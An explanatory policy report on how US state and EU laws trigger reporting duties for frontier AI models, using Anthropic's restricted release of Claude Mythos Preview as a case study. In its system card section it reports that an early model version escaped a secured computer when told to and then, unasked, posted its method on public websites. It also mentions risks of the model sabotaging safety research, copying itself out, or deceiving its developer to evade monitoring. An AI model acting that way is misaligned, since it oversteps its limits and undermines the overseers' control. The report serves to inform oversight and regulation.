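# Regulatory thresholds for releasing frontier AI models, and whether restricted release avoids them

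## How laws decide when a frontier model must be reported and tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The same model can write software, answer questions about medicine or contract law, and work through long tasks on a computer with little help. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. The skills that make them useful could also help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. The European Union and several US states have therefore passed laws requiring these companies to publish their safety plans, assess the worst dangers and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

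Each of these duties has a trigger, the event that starts it. The trigger may be training the model, using it internally, giving the first outsider access, or releasing it to the public. The choice of trigger made little practical difference while developers sold their best models to everyone soon after finishing them. It began to matter in April 2026, when Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to about fifty organisations. Critics of such releases suspect regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer arranges its affairs to fall under lighter rules while doing much the same thing as before. Judging that charge requires knowing which duties exist and what triggers each one.

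### The duties at stake

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. It found that all nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and take measures against those risks. Most also call for incident reports, and a few make an outside check compulsory.

The safety framework describes the developer's practices more than any one model. In it, the developer explains how it looks for severe risks, what level of risk it treats as too high, and what it does when a model reaches that level. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

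California and New York also require a transparency report for each model when it is released. In California, the report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on use. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers must provide the basic report too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out. Developers already publish long accounts of their models, called system cards, and these satisfy the requirement if they contain the required information.

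Evaluating risk means finding out the worst a model could do. US state law sets a high threshold for the harm that counts. In California, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. EU rules cover more, including harm to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

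California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York ordinarily allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property or the environment.

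Legislators disagree most about whether to require outside audits. California legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York legislators also dropped theirs, after fierce opposition, while Illinois legislators kept theirs.

Most of these duties require companies to produce information but let them decide whether to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the Californian law, explains that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the law has companies disclose what they know and gives public bodies the means to check it. If a restricted release does avoid a duty, the main loss is the evidence a report would have given about a model that some organisations are already using.

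### Training computation as a legal measure

A legislature needs some way to pick out frontier models from thousands of lesser ones, preferably before anybody has tested them. Most have chosen training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in making the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, for instance the multiplication of two decimal numbers. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second. The legal measure is a total and has nothing to do with speed.)

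EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then faces the heaviest duties. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The threshold in California and New York is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

It would take 25,000 AI chips about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming each chip is capable of 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent of that capacity goes into useful work. Together, the chips would perform 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 in ten million seconds.

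A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text (pretraining) and then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on the database of the research group Epoch AI, adds together the computation used in these stages. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does the same. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

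Training computation has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training begins. When the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether companies can do this, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. Computation is hard for outsiders to verify. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI counts as notable have no computation figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI estimates it from evidence such as the hardware used and how long it ran. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly nine times California's threshold.

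A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training computation increases. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes about nineteen months to rise tenfold, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

Computation is also only a proxy for capability, and developers keep getting more capability out of each operation. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier Californian bill in 2024, warning that smaller models might turn out as dangerous as the ones it covered. Evidence for this concern comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes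 reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In the same forum thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26, and guesses that they do.

So a model can be among the most capable without being a "frontier model" under California's definition. The developer of such a model would not have to produce a report on release even for a public launch, so limiting who receives the model makes no difference to that requirement.

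### The range of releases

People often talk as if a model were either released or not, but there is a range.

Internal use is at one end, where only the developer's own staff work with the model. This use can be extensive, since developers have their models write code and help with research. Some of the dangers that worry legislators, such as a model that evades oversight, can arise without any customers.

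In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to a named or vetted group outside the company. The group may be five firms or several hundred, and its members may be paying customers, government agencies or testers.

In a broad release, the developer offers the model to the public or to any paying customer, through an app or an interface that lets customers' software send it requests. The model still runs on computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account.

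In the most open form of release, the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters set in training that make up the model. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

Statistics on AI tend not to distinguish between intermediate levels of release. Our World in Data sorts models into open weights, use only through an online service, and no release, with no separate category for a model available to only fifty organisations.

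### Four kinds of trigger

The earliest trigger is training above a computation threshold. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained, or begun to train, a model for which it has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations. This can happen months before the company has a finished model to release.

Internal use of a model can also trigger reporting. Large frontier developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

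California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model. A developer deploys a model by letting a third party use, copy or change it, or build it into other software. The definition sets no minimum number of recipients, so supplying the model to a single outsider is enough to require a report.

Reach means whether the public can use the model, or how many users it has. For example, according to CalMatters' summary, an older Californian rule requires the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about the system's training data before it "is made publicly available to Californians for use".

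Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model called Heron at a steady pace from January to the end of April, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its engineers start using Heron in May. In July the company gives five banks access for their daily business, and nobody else ever gets it. Suppose also that four laws all require a published report on the model's risks and differ only in what triggers that requirement.

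| Trigger in the imagined law | Must the company publish a report? | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | February, with training a third done |
| Internal use | Yes | May, when the engineers start |
| First supply to any outsider | Yes | July, when the first bank gets access |
| Reach: service to the public | No | Never, unless access widens |

By limiting Heron to five banks, the company avoids the reporting requirement only where that requirement depends on the model's reach. The limit makes no difference under the first-supply law, which applies as soon as the company supplies the model to one bank. The computation and internal-use laws would apply even if the company had no customers.

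If the reach law counted users instead, with a threshold of one million, whether a model reached it would depend on how the law defined a user. A company whose customers were five banks, each giving 250,000 employees access to the model, would have 1.25 million users if every employee with access counted, but five if only customers did.

Actual statutes also combine triggers. California's law uses training computation to determine which models it covers, and it requires a report on each covered model when the developer first supplies it. If Heron had needed only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would not have had to publish a transparency report on it in July, whether it sold access to five banks or to the public.

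### Why "broad deployment" is seldom the test

Much of the policy debate is about public launches. After the restricted release of Mythos, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes a federal testing body's agreements with AI companies as a way to assess models "before public release". This focus could easily suggest that the law does not apply to a model until it is on general sale, and that Heron, with its five banks, has not been deployed.

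California's law uses the same word, "deploy", but its definition leads to the opposite result. Under the statute, giving the first bank access to a model counts as deploying it, even though the word usually suggests a launch. Other laws may instead use "placing on the market" or "the public", and each phrase has its own meaning in its law, so a general idea of broad or narrow release can't replace the legal definitions.

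Small exceptions matter as much as the main definition. In AGORA's text of the Californian law, a developer does not "deploy" a model by making it available to a third party for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. If the five banks had received Heron mainly to test it and report its faults, the company could have given it to them in July without publishing a transparency report.

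## Claude Mythos Preview: a frontier model for about fifty organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The model is general-purpose, but Anthropic held it back largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme for sharing the model, reported that the company had used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering,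 and often worked out how to exploit them.

An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws and use them before anyone fixed them. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to catch up soon (in June it guessed 6 to 12 months).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, describes the Mythos models as a massive leap in hacking ability if Anthropic's claims are true. It also notes that sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests.

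### Who received the model, and on what terms

Published counts of the recipients differ, mostly because they refer to different groups or dates. The April announcement lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. That makes a little over fifty, which fits the "roughly 50 initial partners" in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June. The same page announced about 150 more, which brought the total to about 200.

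The terms of access limited recipients to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and stage mock attacks on their own networks. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. At those rates, having the model read two million tokens of code and write 200,000 tokens of analysis would cost $75.

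Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Amazon's documentation page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, describes the model as a "gated research preview" and lists it as available from Northern Virginia and Melbourne, but not from any location in the EU.

The recipients also had a less restricted model than the public would have had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company monitored partners' use for signs of cyber misuse but did not block suspicious exchanges, so that defenders could work freely. If it released a model with similar skills to the public, it planned to block prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and in many or most cases riskier dual-use requests, such as writing exploits. Anthropic kept its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, though it could exempt approved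 users from them.

Vetting the recipients therefore provided much of the protection that filters would provide in a public product. Vetting only works if outsiders can't get access, and according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, reports emerged within weeks that unauthorised users had done so.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic published the system card on the day of the announcement. The card is about 245 pages long and was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available. It covers the model's capabilities, its potential to help with chemical and biological weapons, its behaviour when working unsupervised, and the reasons for the restricted release. Some of the tests relate to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses for legal obligations. The framework's figures for catastrophic harm are close to those in California's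 law.

Some of the card's most useful evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing and internal use. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning about these incidents if Anthropic had published nothing.

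A second document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), assesses the risk that the model might act against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It redacted parts of the public version and left out every route to harm that depends on use by outsiders, on the grounds that so few had access. The restricted release therefore shortened the published analysis, though it did not prevent publication. Whether the omission was reasonable depends on how much accidental damage about fifty large organisations could do with the model. Anthropic itself was urging them not to leave it unmonitored where it could cause significant harm.

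### Who could test the model

Several outside bodies examined the model before the announcement, including Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released the most detailed public results six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the simpler one, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at the expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The harder test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude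 Opus 4.6, the next best model.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished the company attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten. Anthropic gave this version to its partners too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The partners then had a noticeably stronger model, under the same name, than the one AISI had described in April.

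Authorities elsewhere in Europe had much less information about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The Decoder attributes AISI's early access to its technical staff and its record of testing at least 16 models. European banks were among the most alarmed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, because the model could quickly expose weaknesses in their software.

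### How access widened

The about 150 organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and added industries the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Later that month, a US export-control order cut off two newer Anthropic models, but Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

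In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. The newest model in the line is open to vetted life scientists as well as cyberdefenders, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Access is now closer to a licence that qualified people can apply for than a list of chosen partners. The program may grow much larger, since Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A release on that scale could still be restricted, with every user vetted, yet reach more people than many public products do.

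### What Anthropic's own policy required

Anthropic also has voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, the company also commits to publishing a discussion of any model it deploys publicly that is significantly more capable than those in the last report. It commits to doing the same within 30 days of judging that a model used internally could pose significant risks beyond those it has already covered.

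| Stage | What version 3.1 required Anthropic to publish | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A discussion within 30 days of judging that the model could pose significant new risks | Published on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began |
| Restricted release | No separate rule | Published the system card and risk update with the announcement |
| Broad release | A discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model | Did not release the model broadly |

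None of these publication rules applied before internal use began. Anthropic still delayed wide internal use for 24 hours to test the model for signs of dangerous behaviour, which it had not done with earlier models. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic later acknowledged that the 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only during monitored use.

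Internal use began on the same day that Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy and published its first Risk Report. In a forum post, *joanv's Shortform*, joanv asked whether that report should have mentioned Mythos. The policy's wording makes this hard for an outsider to answer. An internal model falls within the policy only once Anthropic determines that it could pose significant new risks, and the 30 days run from that determination, so six weeks of internal use before publication does not in itself show a breach. The policy has this weakness more generally, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the new reports increase transparency but still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

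The policy has no rule for a model that fifty outside organisations are using. If supplying them counted as public deployment, Anthropic had to provide a discussion immediately. If it didn't, only the rule on internal use applied, and Anthropic could have provided the discussion later, or not at all if it saw no significant new risk. The system card doesn't settle which rule applied, because Anthropic describes its decision to "release the model to a small number of partners" but writes in a footnote that the model "has not been released". The ambiguity made little practical difference this time because Anthropic published everything on the day of the announcement.

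The policy also did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, as the company says in another footnote. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks by human users, which were the main reason for the restriction.

Earlier and later versions handle limited access differently. According to the change log in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 version had a lighter standard for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, which required access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive adversarial testing that a general release had to pass. The July edition still has only the two triggers, public deployment and internal use, but they now cover different risks. If Anthropic publicly deploys a markedly more capable model, it must analyse risks including chemical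 and biological weapons, unless it has already done so for a comparable model. The internal trigger covers only misalignment and automated research. If Anthropic decided that a future restricted release was not public deployment, it could omit the weapons analysis and still comply.

### Outside organisations doing their own work

The recipients were organisations separate from Anthropic, and several of them, including Google and Microsoft, develop their own AI models. Anthropic said on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. It also states that its own staff had the model first. The first outside use therefore came between 24 February and the announcement.

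METR, Epoch AI and AISI received the model to evaluate it. The Glasswing partners used it mainly to examine and improve their own software, though they also shared lessons with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, by early June the partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and many were also having it write repairs and check new code before release.

Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The eleven outside partners it named are all American. The nationality of the other 40 or so is harder to establish because Anthropic did not publish their names in April. Although none of the named partners is from the EU, the system card identifies a subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

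## California, New York and Illinois: what counts as deployment

Three US states have passed laws specifically about frontier models, but only California's was in force when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, eleven days before the Mythos announcement. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it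 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its rules on safety frameworks and audits start in 2028.

The New York amendments copied much of California's law, and Illinois legislators worked from both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models there as well as elsewhere. This assumption is safe for a broad release but less safe for a release to five firms.

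### One outside user is enough

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software. New York's amended act, printed as *A. 9449*, has the same definition. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), except for one extra word in its exception for testers.

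Making a model available to one recipient is enough to count as deployment, as with Heron's first bank. The model is available as soon as the bank's login works, even if no one there has used it yet. It doesn't matter whether the bank pays or whether the public knows the model exists.

Internal use is not deployment under the three enacted laws, but another bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined deploying a model to include using it, as well as making it available to "one or more third parties". Under that wording, Anthropic would have deployed Mythos Preview on 24 February, when its own staff started using it.

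None of the three acts defines "third party", so it is not entirely clear whether related companies count. The acts define affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but use the term only when adding up revenue. A developer that gave its model to a sister company could therefore argue that no third party had received it. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so a developer supplying a model to a federal agency under a secrecy contract might not have to publish a report.

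In New York, the recipients' location can also matter, because the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A broad release will reach somebody in New York, but a developer that trains a model in California and supplies it only to five firms in Texas could stay outside the act. If the act had been in force, Mythos Preview would not have avoided it this way, because JPMorganChase, one of the named partners, is a New York bank.

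California's act has no express territorial limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* suggests it may therefore apply outside the state, while Cooley points out that California courts generally presume state laws do not. The question matters little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco.

New York's original RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so a developer now has to publish a report when it deploys a model but does not have to show that the model is safe enough. In any of the three states, a developer that avoids "deploying" a model avoids only the transparency report. Only large companies must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report, so they gain more than small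 ones by avoiding it.

### Testing the model or using it

Giving a model to an outsider is not deployment if it is done "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its risk assessment before giving the model to outside testers.

The recipient has to be developing or evaluating the model itself. AISI was evaluating Mythos Preview when it ran the model against simulated networks to find out what the model could do. But a bank that runs the model over its own code to find flaws for its engineers to fix is using the model to evaluate its software.

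One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the work would continue if the developer already knew everything it wanted to know about the model. A hired tester would have no reason to continue, but the bank would keep using the model because its code would still have flaws.

Cases with mixed purposes are harder to classify. Suppose the bank searches its code for a month and sends the developer a weekly list of false alarms, which the developer uses to retrain the model. The word "primary" allows for a second purpose, but the acts don't specify whose purpose counts. The phrase describes making the model available, which the developer does, so the developer's reasons for giving access probably matter more than the bank's reasons for wanting it.

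This helps the case for reading the exception widely enough to cover a scheme like Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos Preview. A developer can't learn from simulations alone how well a model hacks real systems, and AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Having fifty organisations try the model on their own software is a more realistic test, and the thousands of serious flaws they found are evidence of the model's ability as well as a benefit to the partners. The exception isn't limited to professional testers, unpaid work or small groups. "Developing" a model could include developing its safeguards, and Anthropic planned stricter ones for any public model with similar skills. In practice, a developer also has less reason to hold a field trial before a launch if both require the same report.

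The legislative record slightly supports this argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, describes a duty to publish a report "for each released model". "Released" suggests a launch more than a trial. But the analysis gives the definition of "deploy" without mentioning the exception, so it is poor evidence of how legislators understood the exception.

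The wider reading fits Glasswing badly in any case. Anthropic presented the scheme as a way to secure important software before attackers had similar tools, limited the partners to that kind of work, and set a price for using the model after the preview. If learning from customers were enough to qualify, a developer could call any release a trial and never publish a report, since every software company learns from its customers. California's act requires a liberal construction in favour of its purposes, and one of its findings is that voluntary reporting by developers had been uneven and the state needed mandatory reports. A court would therefore probably read the exception narrowly. New York's act has no such requirement, so a developer has slightly more room to argue there.

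In Illinois the exception also covers "researching" the model. A university group that receives a model to study how it stores facts would qualify without having to describe its work as evaluation. The research must be about the model, so supplying one to a drug company that uses it to look for new antibiotics would still be deployment.

The exception matters most for the weeks before the Mythos announcement, because a transparency report is due no later than deployment. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. A report first published that day was late if the law covered the model and the early use counted as deployment, but on time if Anthropic had given early access mainly to learn how the model performed and decide how to release it. Anthropic could defend that purpose more easily for those weeks than for the following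 months, when it had an announced scheme with published prices.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

All three acts apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces this threshold to Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal order that required developers of models this large to report to the government.

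The acts count every integer or floating-point operation equally, regardless of its precision. Vladimir Nesov notes in the forum thread started by backslashN that older AI chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer that trains with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would therefore reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about half the time on the same chips.

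Suppose one company trains a model, Wren, with 9 × 10^25 operations and offers it to 30 million people through an app. Another trains Kite with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a third more, and supplies it to five engineering firms for their daily work.

The company that made Wren does not have to publish a transparency report or file incident reports under any of the three acts, because Wren is below the computation threshold. Its millions of users do not change this. The company that made Kite must publish a transparency report by the time the first engineering firm gets access. Restricting Kite to five firms does not remove this requirement, although using a quarter less computation would have avoided it.

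Wren could still cross the threshold later. If the company trained it with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, and the company would need to publish a report before offering the retrained model. Cooley warns developers that further training can push a model over the threshold.

A developer might instead make a small model by distillation, which means training it on a large model's outputs. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, whatever their size, but the amendments removed that provision. The remaining text counts computation that a developer applies to an existing model. A distilled model is usually a separate model, so the computation used to train the large model probably does not count toward it. A company could restrict its large model to a few partners, publish a report on it, and then sell a distilled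 version to the public without a second report.

California's whistleblower rules apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained at least one model above that threshold. If the company that made Kite had also made Wren, the state would protect employees responsible for assessing serious risks who warned the Attorney General that Wren posed a catastrophic danger.

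California's legislators expected the threshold to miss some dangerous models, and acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. This suggests a different gap, since these models came from a leading developer and some advanced the frontier.

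IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had proposed lowering the figure to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also pointed to an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that had fallen outside regulation because of the higher threshold.

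The disclosure is more credible because Anthropic had reasons not to make it. Developers usually treat their computation figures as trade secrets, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But the phrase "most of the Claude models" does not identify which ones were below the threshold, so an outsider can't use it to check whether a particular release needed a report.

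Changing the number would take a new statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust who the law covers, but legislators removed that power.

### Was Mythos Preview above the threshold?

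Public evidence does not show whether Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 operations to train. It was Anthropic's most capable model when the company announced it, so it is one of the more likely exceptions to Kaplan's "most".

Outside estimates are too rough to decide a legal question. Nesov had guessed that Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in their initial training, but after Kaplan's disclosure concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. If so, the original guess was at least three times too high for those models, an error large enough to change whether a law appears to cover a model. In discussing the larger models, Nesov uses the same figure for Claude Fable 5.0, but only as a supposition.

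Anthropic's conduct provides some indirect evidence. The system card reports tests under the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which suggests that Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as a regulated model. It may have done so out of caution, or because the threshold in European law is ten times lower.

If the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, California required Anthropic to publish a report once it supplied the model to its first partner for anything other than development or evaluation. Otherwise, California did not require the system card that Anthropic published.

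### When a changed model needs a new report

All three acts require a developer to report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but none defines that phrase. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report.

Each company therefore writes its own test. It must then follow that test, because failing to comply with its own framework is a violation, but the acts don't prevent it from choosing a lenient test. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they may have no published test.

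In AISI's tests, the second version of Mythos Preview did better than the first at simulated attacks on company networks. Hacking was the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. If the law covered the model, Anthropic had to decide whether the new version was a substantial modification. The answer might depend on whether a modification is judged by the added training or by the model's dangerous abilities.

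Giving more people access to the same model does not modify it. When Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June, the increase alone did not require another report. The same reasoning could apply to a public release. Suppose the company that made Kite publishes a report when the five engineering firms get access, then sells the same model to the public a year later. The company could claim that it does not have to publish a second report, because Kite has not been modified and is arguably no longer "new".

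This is a weakness in the acts, because a risk assessment for releasing a model to a few vetted firms, like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, can leave out dangers that become serious once anyone can use the model. The weakness matters less in practice because developers usually add filters before a public launch, which might count as a substantial modification, and because a large developer's framework must cover how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model.

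### The duties that do not depend on deployment

The transparency report is the main duty that deployment triggers. The other duties listed here apply to a developer even if its model has never left the company.

| Duty | Triggered by deployment? | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Yes | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Published safety framework * | No | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
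| Summaries of risk from internal use * | No | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Incident reports | No | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state * | No, developing a model in the state is enough | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit * | No | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

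The duties marked with an asterisk apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives in imminent danger applies in all three states.

The disclosure statement is mainly a form of registration. A large developer must give New York and Illinois its business names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The statement does not have to describe the developer's models.

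The summaries of internal risk contain more useful information, but only officials see them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. As a result, a large developer reports its assessments only to the state until a model has its first outside user, after which it must publish a summary.

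Incident reporting also covers internal use, and the state's form must include a question on whether the incident was connected with internal use. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

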